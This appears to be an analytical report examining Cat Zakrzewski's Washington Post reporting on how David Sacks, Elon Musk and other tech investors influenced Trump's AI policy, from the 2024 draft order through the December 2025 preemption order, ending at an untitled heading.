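# Cat Zakrzewski's reporting on David Sacks, Elon Musk and other tech figures in Trump's AI policy

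## The reporter and the draft order of July 2024

Cat Zakrzewski is a White House reporter for The Washington Post who covers the influence of technology investors and executives on Donald Trump's second administration. The two most prominent on artificial intelligence are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (informally the "AI and crypto czar") from January 2025 to March 2026, and Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. Both men served as special government employees, a status that federal law reserves for temporary advisers who may work up to 130 days in any 365. These advisers may keep their private work and, with a waiver, some investments that their advice could affect.

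Outsiders can't easily tell how much such people changed Trump's AI policy and how much they just supported plans he already had. Zakrzewski's reporting provides some evidence, starting with a draft executive order that she described six months before Trump returned to office.

Zakrzewski's first journalism job was at Wall Street Journal Pro, where she covered venture capital and startups, according to a Post staff note that Talking Biz News reprinted. At the Post she was the founding writer of The Technology 202, a newsletter on relations between Silicon Valley and Washington, and after more than two and a half years she moved to the technology-policy beat. *Zakrzewski joining Washington Post White House team* (Roush, 2025) lists among her work there a joint account of Musk's overhaul of Twitter's safety teams and reporting on Facebook's failure to deal with hate speech in poorer countries.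 In January 2025, after six years on technology policy, she joined the White House team to cover how tech billionaires were shaping the new administration.

### The Biden order and its critics

Many of these investors wanted to get rid of Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order), which Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Zakrzewski co-wrote the Post's story on it that day. The order covered many subjects, but section 4.2 matters most here (Federal Register, 2023). In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defense, to require the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful general-purpose models.

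Those companies had to provide ongoing reports on their current and planned training work and how they secured it. The reports also had to cover who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and how the holder protected them. Finally, they had to include the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of it. Until NIST, a federal standards agency, wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to hand over any results they already had on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

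The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

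Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government what they were building and how the tests had gone, but they did not need a license to release anything. In Washington in 2024, "safety-oriented policy" largely meant this kind of mandatory disclosure, along with testing guidelines from NIST and evaluation tools from the Energy Department.

Opposition formed within days, and Stars and Stripes (2023) carried an account of it that November. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned against rules that only the largest firms could satisfy. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. The heads of the startups Replit and Mistral signed a letter of protest that his firm sent to Biden. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, thought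 that big companies' lobbyists would shape the rules to disadvantage smaller rivals, and that exaggerated talk of human extinction gave governments an excuse to regulate.

The critics could point out that the big companies were asking for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Congress that the technology could "go quite wrong", and Microsoft's Brad Smith had supported licensing by an independent body. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that incumbents had turned the state against their competitors. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, drew the opposite lesson from the companies' position. He said that until then only the developers had tested their own models, and that they should not be left to "mark their own homework".

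The text of the order only partly supports the charge of capture. A small company training a small model had nothing to report under section 4.2, so the direct burden fell on the large companies that the order supposedly protected. But the Commerce Department could change the technical conditions at any time, and a startup might reasonably wonder whether they would cover it in three years. Open-source developers had a more specific worry, because they publish their weights for anyone to download and a rule about guarding weights suits them poorly.

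By July 2024 the complaint had become a reason to back Trump. Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen endorsed him in a 90-minute podcast, which Hetzner (2024) summarized for Fortune in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. Andreessen said the order would create an "OPEC of AI". In Hetzner's summary, the pair feared that the government would decide who could operate supercomputers, which goes well beyond a duty to report them. AI was one of their three grievances. The others were the treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, and Andreessen called the tax "the final straw".

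### What the Post saw

Zakrzewski's story, *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), ran in The Washington Post the same week, during the Republican convention in Milwaukee and a few days after a gunman tried to kill Trump. It was based on a copy of a draft executive order that no other outlet had seen.

The draft order had a section titled "Make America First in AI". It called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure AI systems against foreign adversaries.

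The last proposal is the most interesting of the three because it would have AI models examined, with industry in the lead, rather than simply deregulating them. The article does not say whether a company could refuse an evaluation, who would see the results, or whether a bad result would have any consequence. Depending on those details, an industry-led agency could be a serious technical body or a way for developers to keep grading themselves.

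It is less clear who wrote the order. Employees of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) had been "involved in the effort", according to one person the Post did not name. Larry Kudlow, Trump's former chief economic adviser, led AFPI with other veterans of the first term, and the Daily Herald later described it as a "holding house" for top Trump officials between his two administrations. Zakrzewski noted that the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, was also drafting its own AI policies for Project 2025, a blueprint from which the Trump campaign had distanced itself.

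AFPI's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, said that the document did not represent the institute's "official position" and that AFPI did not coordinate with any campaign. She added that the institute received thousands of policy ideas a month and that this was an example of them. She did not call the document a fake, and an institute can decline to adopt a paper that its own employees helped to write. But her account suggests that the idea came from outside, whereas the anonymous person said that staff had worked on the draft. The campaign responded by sending the Post a link to a 2023 blog post, which warned that no policy announcement was official unless it came from Trump or an authorized member of his campaign. It did not dispute the draft's existence or its contents.

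### How far the evidence reaches

Much White House reporting relies on materials like these, a leaked draft and an anonymous source. A draft shows what somebody wrote, but it is weak evidence that a president will sign it. The person who leaks it often wants to promote the plan or stop it, and readers seldom learn which.

In its ethics policy, as archived in February 2020, The Washington Post told reporters to be reluctant to grant anonymity and required at least one editor to know each source's identity. The paper preferred two independent sources for facts that depended on confidential informants, though a relevant document could sometimes serve as the second. Senior editors had to discuss a story before the paper published it on one person's word. The Post also asked reporters to tell readers as much as possible about why an unnamed source deserved confidence.

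By those standards, the July story's account of the draft's contents is better supported than its account of AFPI's role. The paper's staff read the draft itself, but AFPI's role appears to be sourced to "a person familiar with the matter" who wanted to discuss private plans. Readers cannot tell from that description whether the person worked for AFPI, the campaign or a rival. Editors may have known more, and the document may have shown signs of where it came from, but the published article includes no such information.

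Most of the links to Silicon Valley were public events, and nobody disputed them. Trump had attended a fundraiser at Sacks's home in San Francisco and appeared on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks hosts with other investors. He said there that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him America needed more energy for AI to compete with China. Sacks was due to speak at the convention. Musk and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman had endorsed Trump after the shooting. Chamath Palihapitiya, another of the podcast's hosts, said on air that real change was possible if Trump could build a cabinet from the technical people now coming forward to support him.

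Zakrzewski concluded from these facts that the draft signaled how a second Trump administration "may pursue" policies favorable to Silicon Valley investors and companies. This was a reasonable and hedged inference about whom the policy would please. Nobody in the article said that Sacks, Musk or any other investor had written any of the draft, asked for it or read it.

Zakrzewski wrote that more military spending on AI would probably benefit companies that already worked for the Pentagon, and named Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Scale, which prepares training data. Key executives at these firms had supported Trump and had close ties to his party. That gives them a motive and makes them reasonable candidates for having written the draft, but it doesn't show that they had a role. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024),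 a manifesto posted on July 5, names bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups and calls for new companies to reinvent the military industrial base with autonomy and AI. This is close in spirit to the draft's combination of lighter rules and military projects. But people who move in the same circles can arrive at the same program without sharing drafts, and both ideas were already common on the American right.

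The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon and so could also gain from a military AI program. As a cloud provider, Amazon also stood to come under Biden's proposed rules on foreign customers. The July article, as syndicated, mentions neither Bezos nor Amazon. Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, found that the paper's reporters routinely disclosed such ties, but that at least three editorials in two weeks had not. One of them defended Trump's demolition of the East Wing to make way for a ballroom, to which Amazon was a major donor. The Post added the disclosure after an outside journalism professor asked about it. These lapses were on the opinion side, which Bezos had remade that year and which the Post keeps separate from its newsroom, so they give little reason to doubt Zakrzewski's work.

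A second interest arose later. On April 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership under which ChatGPT shows summaries and quotations from Post articles, with links. The partnership cannot have affected the 2024 story, but it is relevant to the later ones. Jewish World Review's copy of the Post's June 2026 article on Trump's AI security order includes a sentence disclosing it.

### A promise already made

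The draft was news because of what it would have put in place of Biden's order, since repealing that order was already Republican policy. In its platform dated July 8, 2024, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", and Zakrzewski quoted the passage in her article. Even earlier, soon after Biden signed the order, Trump had begun to signal on the campaign trail that he would cancel it, Fortune (2024) reported.

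Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, some weeks after choosing Sacks as an adviser. He had committed to rescinding it before Musk endorsed him and before the Post described the draft, which limits the credit anyone can claim for the decision. Investors may well have helped give him the idea, since Andreessen Horowitz and others had been attacking the order since November 2023, but they would have done so through public argument and campaign politics, and many people would share the credit.

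Republicans gave two reasons in their platform for opposing the order. They said that it hindered innovation, which was also the venture capitalists' complaint, and that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The second reason probably had more to do with other parts of the order. Defense One (2024) noted that by July 2024 these had led to guardrails on agencies' use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. A Republican president would therefore have had grounds to repeal the order even without friends in Silicon Valley.

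The platform had only one sentence on what should follow, which said Republicans supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Almost any policy could fit that description. The July draft was one early attempt to propose something specific, and its central image, the Manhattan Project, later returned. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* that the administration compared the Genesis Mission, a federal AI research program Trump launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project. The resemblance does not show that the later officials worked from the earlier draft. If investors and executives changed the course of Trump's AI policy, the evidence should be in the choices he had not yet made when he took office.

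## Sacks and Musk enter the White House, December 2024 to July 2025

Trump announced Sacks's appointment on December 5, 2024, a month after winning the election. Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" on AI and cryptocurrency and lead a presidential council of science and technology advisers, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). The position was new. As Bloomberg Government noted in *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024), a White House adviser has no legal authority. Sacks couldn't issue rules or give agencies orders, so his influence would depend on whether Trump and agency heads took his advice.

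He also did the job part-time. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the Post that Sacks alternated weeks between the White House and the San Francisco Bay Area to stay under the 130-day limit. In the same profile, which NZ Herald carried, Sacks called himself "a bit of a bridge" between Silicon Valley and Washington. His connection to Musk went back to their time at PayPal. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, later invested in Musk's companies, and he helped Musk take over Twitter.

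### What Zakrzewski found during the transition

In mid-January 2025, Zakrzewski and her colleague Jacqueline Alemany reported in *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader* that Marc Andreessen had been quietly recruiting and interviewing candidates for jobs across the new administration. They cited three unnamed people, and Andreessen had said on a podcast that he was interviewing candidates. One person, who spoke regularly with Trump, said Andreessen also gave advice on posts at the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

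The reporters found that at least ten of Trump's picks for key roles had professional ties to Andreessen, Musk or the investor Peter Thiel. One was Sriram Krishnan, who left Andreessen Horowitz and became a senior White House adviser on AI. Some of these jobs had little to do with AI, and a professional tie doesn't show who persuaded Trump to choose someone.

The article also contains the best account of Sacks's views on AI regulation before he took office. On December 20, 2024, he spoke at a three-hour lunch for technology investors at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Sacks said Trump was committed to revoking the Biden order. He described the order as the work of Democratic insiders for Democratic insiders and said it would have mandated "woke" AI. He promised a sensible process for deciding what AI needed from government, and he didn't think it needed much.

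The Post saw the invitation, and two partners at one of the host firms named some of the guests, so the event is well documented. The account of what Sacks said came from one unnamed person familiar with the speech, and his representative declined to comment. The account is still believable because it matches what he and other Republicans were saying in public.

Zakrzewski and Alemany wrote that venture capitalists had pressed Trump to revoke the order. They also wrote that it required companies to test the safety of their systems, which slightly overstates section 4.2. His fellow investors' usual objection was about startups, but Sacks's complaint about "woke" AI was about the order's passages on equity and algorithmic discrimination.

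The Center for AI Policy (2024), which wanted Congress to require safe AI, nevertheless called Sacks "experienced and thoughtful" on the day of his appointment and said it looked forward to working with him. OpenAI seemed to have more to fear. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s nightmare*, considered how Sacks could affect the company with Musk as his "wingman".

### Musk's warnings and Musk's company

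Musk had warned about AI for a decade. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and in August 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against that bill.

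He also had a commercial interest. Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Musk left in 2018 after a power struggle. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he started a competitor, xAI, registering it the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. By December 2024 he was suing OpenAI and calling Altman, its chief executive, "Swindly Sam", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk is ratcheting up his attacks on his old partner* (2024).

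Observers therefore had trouble predicting what Musk would tell Trump. His warnings suggested that he might want to keep some of Biden's safety requirements, but as the owner of xAI, he might also want light rules for his own company or trouble for OpenAI. Even his advice might not have revealed his motive, since he could demand strict tests of OpenAI's models because he feared a disaster or because he wanted to slow a competitor. His support for the California bill is some evidence that he was sincere, because the bill would probably have covered xAI too.

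Two weeks before the inauguration, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told Bloomberg in an interview that he expected bad behavior from Musk but doubted Musk would go as far as using the government against a competitor.

### Stargate

The first test came on Trump's second day in office and concerned money more than safety. Altman had prepared for it carefully. A few days before the inauguration, he told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence, during Trump's presidency. Three people familiar with the call described it to The New York Times, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2025). At the inauguration, Musk had a place on the dais, while Altman watched from an overflow room.

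On January 21, Trump announced Stargate at the White House alongside Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Trump said the joint venture, which would build data centers and other infrastructure for AI, would invest "$500 billion, at least" in the United States. The news surprised Musk, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, whose story To Vima reprinted as *The Inside Story of How Altman and Musk Went From Friends*. Altman had arranged meetings in Palm Beach and calls with the White House without Musk learning of the plan.

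Musk responded on X, his social network, that the main investors "don't actually have the money". He added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." Fortune (2025) called his criticism a rare split with Trump. Altman replied on X that Musk was wrong, said work had started at the first site and invited him to visit it. The Post reported that Altman also told OpenAI's employees to "simply ignore" the criticism.

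Musk never named his source. His claim and the announcement could both have been accurate, because the partners planned to spend the $500 billion over four years and didn't need it all on the first day. But if they had secured only a small amount, Trump had presented as fact a total they hoped to reach.

The White House sided with Altman. Karoline Leavitt, Trump's press secretary, said on Wednesday that Americans should take the word of the president and "those CEOs". According to Fortune (2025), an unnamed Trump ally told Politico that Musk was abusing his closeness to the president. When reporters asked Trump whether Musk's criticism bothered him, he said, "He hates one of the people in the deal." Nolan, who reported the exchange in *Trump staffers are reportedly ‘furious’ with Elon Musk* (2025), took him to mean Altman.

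This is strong evidence that Musk's influence had limits. He had spent more than $270 million on the election and had rarely left Trump's side for months, yet he didn't know about the administration's first big AI announcement and couldn't stop it once he found out. It is weaker evidence that Altman influenced policy. Altman obtained the president's endorsement for a private investment, which most presidents would be glad to give, and he didn't have to change Trump's mind to get it.

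### Musk leaves and Altman gains

Musk's main work in government was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a campaign to cut federal spending and staff. He left at the end of May 2025, and within a week he and Trump were attacking each other in public.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Vance brokered a truce between Trump and Musk* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the break, based on more than a dozen interviews, most of them anonymous. On Musk's last day, a White House aide gave Trump printouts showing that Jared Isaacman, Musk's choice to lead NASA, had donated to Democrats. Trump withdrew the nomination. Three days later Musk attacked Trump's main tax and immigration bill, and on June 5 he agreed with a post on X saying that Congress should impeach Trump. Indianapolis Business Journal's *White House bromance between Trump and Musk suffers epic breakup* reports that Trump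 suggested canceling the government contracts of Musk's companies. In July Musk said he would start a new party.

AI policy hardly appears in either account. Musk and Trump fought about a nomination, the deficit and, according to Trump, subsidies for electric cars. Some of Musk's friends saw a larger conflict between the technology right and Trump's populist supporters, but none of them said he had lost an argument over AI safety. The accounts of his departure don't mention him pressing Trump on the subject during these months.

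Sacks kept his job and stayed on good terms with both Trump and Musk. He told Musk that a split between the two most prominent figures on the right was bad for the country, and he helped Vice President JD Vance and others arrange a truce. Musk dropped his new party and was back at the White House for a dinner in November.

Altman had meanwhile become more welcome at the White House. The Wall Street Journal described his growing access in July and suggested that it could give him more say over AI regulation, in a story To Vima reprinted as *How Sam Altman Outfoxed Elon Musk to Become Trump’s AI Buddy*. By the end of 2025, the fear that Sacks would make trouble for OpenAI on Musk's behalf looked misplaced. Altman wrote of Sacks, "I am grateful we have him", in a post quoted in AFP's *David Sacks* (2025). In May 2026, Altman defeated Musk in the lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from a charity toward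 profit, which PBS covered in *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026).

### Repeal and replacement

Trump canceled nearly 80 Biden-era actions within hours of taking office, including the AI executive order, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). The Republican platform had promised the repeal, so Sacks was describing a commitment the party had already made when he spoke to investors in December.

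Some people who were expected to benefit had trouble saying what was wrong with the old order. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale, told a reporter while in Washington for the inauguration that the order was too long. He would not name anything harmful in it, and he said there were parts that "we strongly agree with". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which published the interview, found that Trump's supporters in the industry weren't sure what would come next.

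On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done because of Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". But KSL's *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence 'free from ideological bias'* noted that he did not name any existing policies that were holding AI back. Most importantly, the order gave Sacks and Trump's science and national security advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

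The case for Sacks's influence is stronger here than with the repeal. The platform didn't call for a six-month planning process. Sacks had promised investors roughly this kind of process five weeks earlier, and Zakrzewski and Alemany had reported it before Trump took office. Trump also signed the order with Sacks beside him. But the order's themes, including the phrase "human flourishing", were already in the platform, and new presidents often cancel a predecessor's policy and ask their staff for a new one. Sacks probably helped to design the process, but a different adviser might well have recommended something similar.

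### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, one day after the deadline. The 28-page document followed more than 10,000 public comments, according to Covington's *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). The plan recommended over 90 federal actions to speed up private innovation, build infrastructure and export American AI.

The AI Action Plan's three named authors were Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. A month earlier, the law firm Mintz had called Sacks the "lead architect" in *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President's Plan* (2025). A member of the drafting team described a more collective effort, with months of research and writing across the federal government, in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in the newsletter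 Hyperdimensional. Sacks clearly shared responsibility for the plan, but his name on the cover doesn't show which ideas were his, and he was working for the government only every other week.

Much of the plan aimed to remove or discourage rules. It called on agencies to find and repeal regulations that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain funds. It directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The same day, Trump signed three orders to speed up permits for data centers, promote AI exports and stop agencies from buying models with a perceived ideological slant. Will Oremus, not Zakrzewski, wrote the Post's explanation of the last order, *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (2025).

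The plan also kept more safety work than its critics might have expected. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models (the most capable at a given time) for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It proposed research on how models work internally and how to control them. It also said federally funded laboratories should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Anthropic, a developer that had often argued for safety rules, said it was encouraged by the emphasis on "strengthening safety testing", according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

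Companies would take part in these evaluations voluntarily, unlike under the Biden order. The plan did not restore the duty to report training runs and test results. Government evaluators would still examine the most powerful models, which was closer to Biden's institute than to the "industry-led" agencies of the 2024 draft.

O'Brien and Swenson (2025), in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ ditches Biden guardrails, ‘red tape’*, wrote that Trump's AI Action Plan embraced proposals from technology lobbyists and from investors who had supported his campaign. The clearest example is electricity. Silicon Valley's "geniuses" had explained AI's need for it to Trump in 2024, and he said that he had learned of it "at David's house", where Sacks held the fundraiser. A year later, power for data centers was a large part of the plan. Presidents rarely say where they got an idea, and Trump's account is better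 evidence of the investors' influence than a list of appointments. He would probably have favored more energy production anyway, but his account suggests that the investors showed him its connection to AI.

The larger companies had adopted similar views by then. In *What's in Trump's new AI policy and why it matters* (Nawaz, 2025), a PBS interview from the day of the plan's release, Oremus said the companies had described AI as dangerous and in need of regulation under Biden, but their message under Trump was to forget the dangers and go "full steam ahead". Because most of the industry was asking for faster construction and fewer rules, it is hard to separate Sacks's contribution from everyone else's.

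Musk deserves much less credit. The plan's evaluations of dangerous capabilities come closest to his old warnings, but Biden's officials had started that work, and none of these accounts of the plan mentions Musk helping to preserve it. He had been out of government for almost eight weeks when the White House published the plan.

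## Investors, state AI laws and the split among Trump's supporters in late 2025

Sacks and many investors wanted the federal government to preempt, or override, state AI laws. The AI Action Plan was only a partial step toward that. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had proposed going further with a moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's tax and immigration bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025).

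The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) counts 38 states that adopted or enacted AI legislation in 2025 and finds no significant federal AI law.

### The argument over 50 sets of rules

AI companies usually sell the same product in every state, so if each state writes its own rules, a company has to follow all of them or build different versions. Investors argued that this hurts startups most, because they can't afford many lawyers. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, quotes Andreessen's post on X: "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." OpenAI and Google lobbied for the same policy as Andreessen's firm, though a year earlier his partner, Horowitz, had accused large companies of using regulation against startups.

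Some Republicans also worried about California. Michael Baumgartner, a congressman from Washington State, said the West Coast market was big enough for California to regulate AI for the whole country if Congress did nothing, The Spokesman-Review reported. Trump himself argued that China would "easily catch us" if companies faced 50 sets of state rules.

The investors' best example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) reports that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the law, came to support broad preemption to get rid of it. The investors' argument was weaker for frontier models, because two large states were moving toward the same rules without Congress. In December, New York's governor proposed rewriting her state's AI safety bill to match California's law almost word for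 word, Axios reported. Trump also exaggerated when he said that companies would need "50 Approvals". Most of the state laws dealt with deepfakes or required disclosure, and a disclosure requirement doesn't make companies get approval before selling a product.

Many of the strongest objections came from populists, the Trump supporters who distrust the tech industry and want limits on AI. The Post set out their case in a November story that appeared in the Daily Herald as *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended states' right to make their own rules and warned about the power of huge companies. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said the country had already let social media damage children's mental health and shouldn't repeat the mistake. Several families had sued chatbot developers that year over harm to teenagers, including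 suicides. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said preemption would wipe out laws like her state's ban on using AI to make sexual images of children.

The populists' other main concern was jobs, but the evidence for it was weaker. The Post cited a Yale study that found no discernible disruption of the labor market from AI, though the heads of Walmart and Amazon had told workers to expect disruption.

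Critics also asked what would replace the state laws. Andreessen had called federal legislation "essential", but the White House and Republican leaders were promoting a proposal in Congress that would override most state AI laws "without any additional federal regulatory framework", according to an Axios report quoted by Nguyen, a reporter at The Verge. If Congress had passed it, companies would have had almost no AI-specific rules to follow in many areas.

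### The draft order and its legal problems

On November 19, 2025, the Post reported that the White House was drafting an executive order that would direct the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The story, which The Indiana Lawyer reprinted as *White House drafts order directing Justice Department to sue states*, relied on a copy of the draft, which an unnamed person familiar with the work confirmed. The reprints of this and the Post's other November stories carry no byline, so this report credits the Post rather than Zakrzewski.

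Fox News credited the Post with first reporting the plan to sue. Shakeel Hashim published the full text of the draft order in the newsletter Transformer as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* and credited The Information, Reuters and Semafor with earlier reports on the document. Readers could soon check the Post's account against the text, which they could not do with the draft order of July 2024.

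An executive order directs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law, so the drafters relied mainly on lawsuits and federal funding. A Justice Department task force would sue states, mostly by arguing that their laws interfered with interstate commerce. The Commerce Department would list objectionable laws and withhold some broadband funds from states with those laws. Other agencies would consider similar conditions for their grants.

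Hashim pointed out that the draft's argument about commerce closely resembled one that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The argument rests on the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It bars states from burdening that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Other commentators had made the same argument, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the firm helped write the draft. Still, Zakrzewski's 2024 story contains no match this close between an investor's proposal and a White House document.

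Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the argument would probably fail against the laws named in the draft. In a 2023 case about California's pork rules, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless the state meant to discriminate against outsiders. Supporters of preemption prefer a 1970 case about cantaloupes, in which the court struck down an Arizona rule because its burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the court noted in that case that the rule was not a safety law. Bullock conceded that the task force might defeat some other state law.

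He considered the money a more serious threat. Congress had set aside $42.45 billion for broadband in 2021, and by one estimate more than $21 billion would be left for purposes other than building networks. The administration might not be allowed to withhold it, since earlier in November a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled against the Transportation Department for attaching immigration conditions to its grants. Even so, a state might drop a bill to avoid years of delay. California and New York could afford to refuse the money, while small, rural and often Republican states would find that harder, so the order would put the most pressure on Trump's own side.

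### AFPI's plan for workers

Five days after the draft leaked, the Post reported that AFPI, the think tank connected to the 2024 draft, would spend $10 million on AI policies to support workers. The Daily Herald reprinted the story as *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who led the project, acknowledged that some Republicans were lobbying for deregulation while others wanted the White House to focus on people who might lose their jobs. He had few specific ideas about how to help those workers.

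The Post cited a Fox News poll in which 58 percent of registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years. It also reported that anger about electricity bills had helped Democrats win races in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia. Marjorie Taylor Greene, until then one of Trump's most loyal supporters in Congress, had joined DeSantis in defending state AI laws.

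The America First Policy Institute (2025) put less emphasis on workers in its own announcement. It called the three-year project "Winning the AI Race" and said the project aligned with the administration's work. The first of the project's four aims was to advance American AI. The second included defending workers, protecting children and opposing "anti-American bias". But the Post was right that the institute had doubts about the industry. Its *America First AI Agenda* criticized "blind optimism" and listed large-scale job losses among the possible harms. The institute sounded more confident by August 2026, when it published *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), a brief arguing that American workers were benefiting from AI.

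The Post also wrote that staff with deep ties to the tech industry had largely developed the White House's approach. It named Sacks, who was still working as an investor, and said Michael Kratsios and Krishnan had played key roles in the AI plan and orders. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale, one of the companies Zakrzewski had expected in 2024 to benefit from military AI, and Krishnan had come from Andreessen Horowitz. The paper gave no source for this account, but public documents support much of it. Sacks and Kratsios had both signed the AI Action Plan, and Trump would soon choose them to draft a federal AI law. Krishnan's contribution is harder to trace because his name doesn't appear on those documents.

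Trump signed a different AI order that day, launching the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department would combine federal computers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses, according to COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’*, a summary by an association of social scientists. Officials compared the program to the Apollo moon landing, but the Post noted that they had announced no new money for it. The order contained none of the leaked language about state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025). Stewart had told the Post that the White House understood the importance of states' rights and that nobody there had taken a "very intransigent position".

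### What Trump signed in December

In early December, Congress left preemption out of the annual defense bill, the second time that year it had refused to pass it. Trump then promised a "ONE RULE" executive order and signed it on December 11. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), kept the lawsuits and the threat to funds. But it included several concessions that were not in the draft, which a user of the forum LessWrong transcribed in *Rumored Trump EO*.

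The drafters had attacked California's law on frontier models as based on "purely speculative suspicion" and blamed such laws on people pursuing "fear-based regulatory capture". The final order dropped both passages but kept the complaint about Colorado. The task force could now challenge only laws inconsistent with the order's policy of minimal regulation, and a state would lose broadband money only for laws the Commerce Department judged "onerous".

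The largest change was to the federal law that Trump wanted. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a proposal for Congress, and Trump told them not to override state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, or state governments' own use of AI. The law firm Cooley's *Showdown* (2025) called these exemptions a key change. They applied only to the proposal for Congress, and nothing in the order stopped the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. Sacks said the administration would do neither. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," he said, as quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

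The White House revised the order after a backlash from Trump's base, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which summarizes a June 2026 Post story. This is believable because the exemptions for children and data centers match the populists' complaints. But the populists sent the White House two alternative drafts in the final week, and Axios reported that this attempt failed.

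Sacks did better, with a role in all six main sections of the signed order, up from five in the draft. NPR reported that he had proposed action against state laws several times before Trump agreed. A December profile carried by LexisNexis (2025) reported that he took the idea directly to Trump after Congress had refused twice. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order but had made no promise to fight state AI laws, so the December order is much better evidence of Sacks's influence than the repeal was. Cruz and the largest AI companies also wanted the December order.

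The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In March, Trump released a framework for a federal law, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as comprehensive.

### Leading the Future

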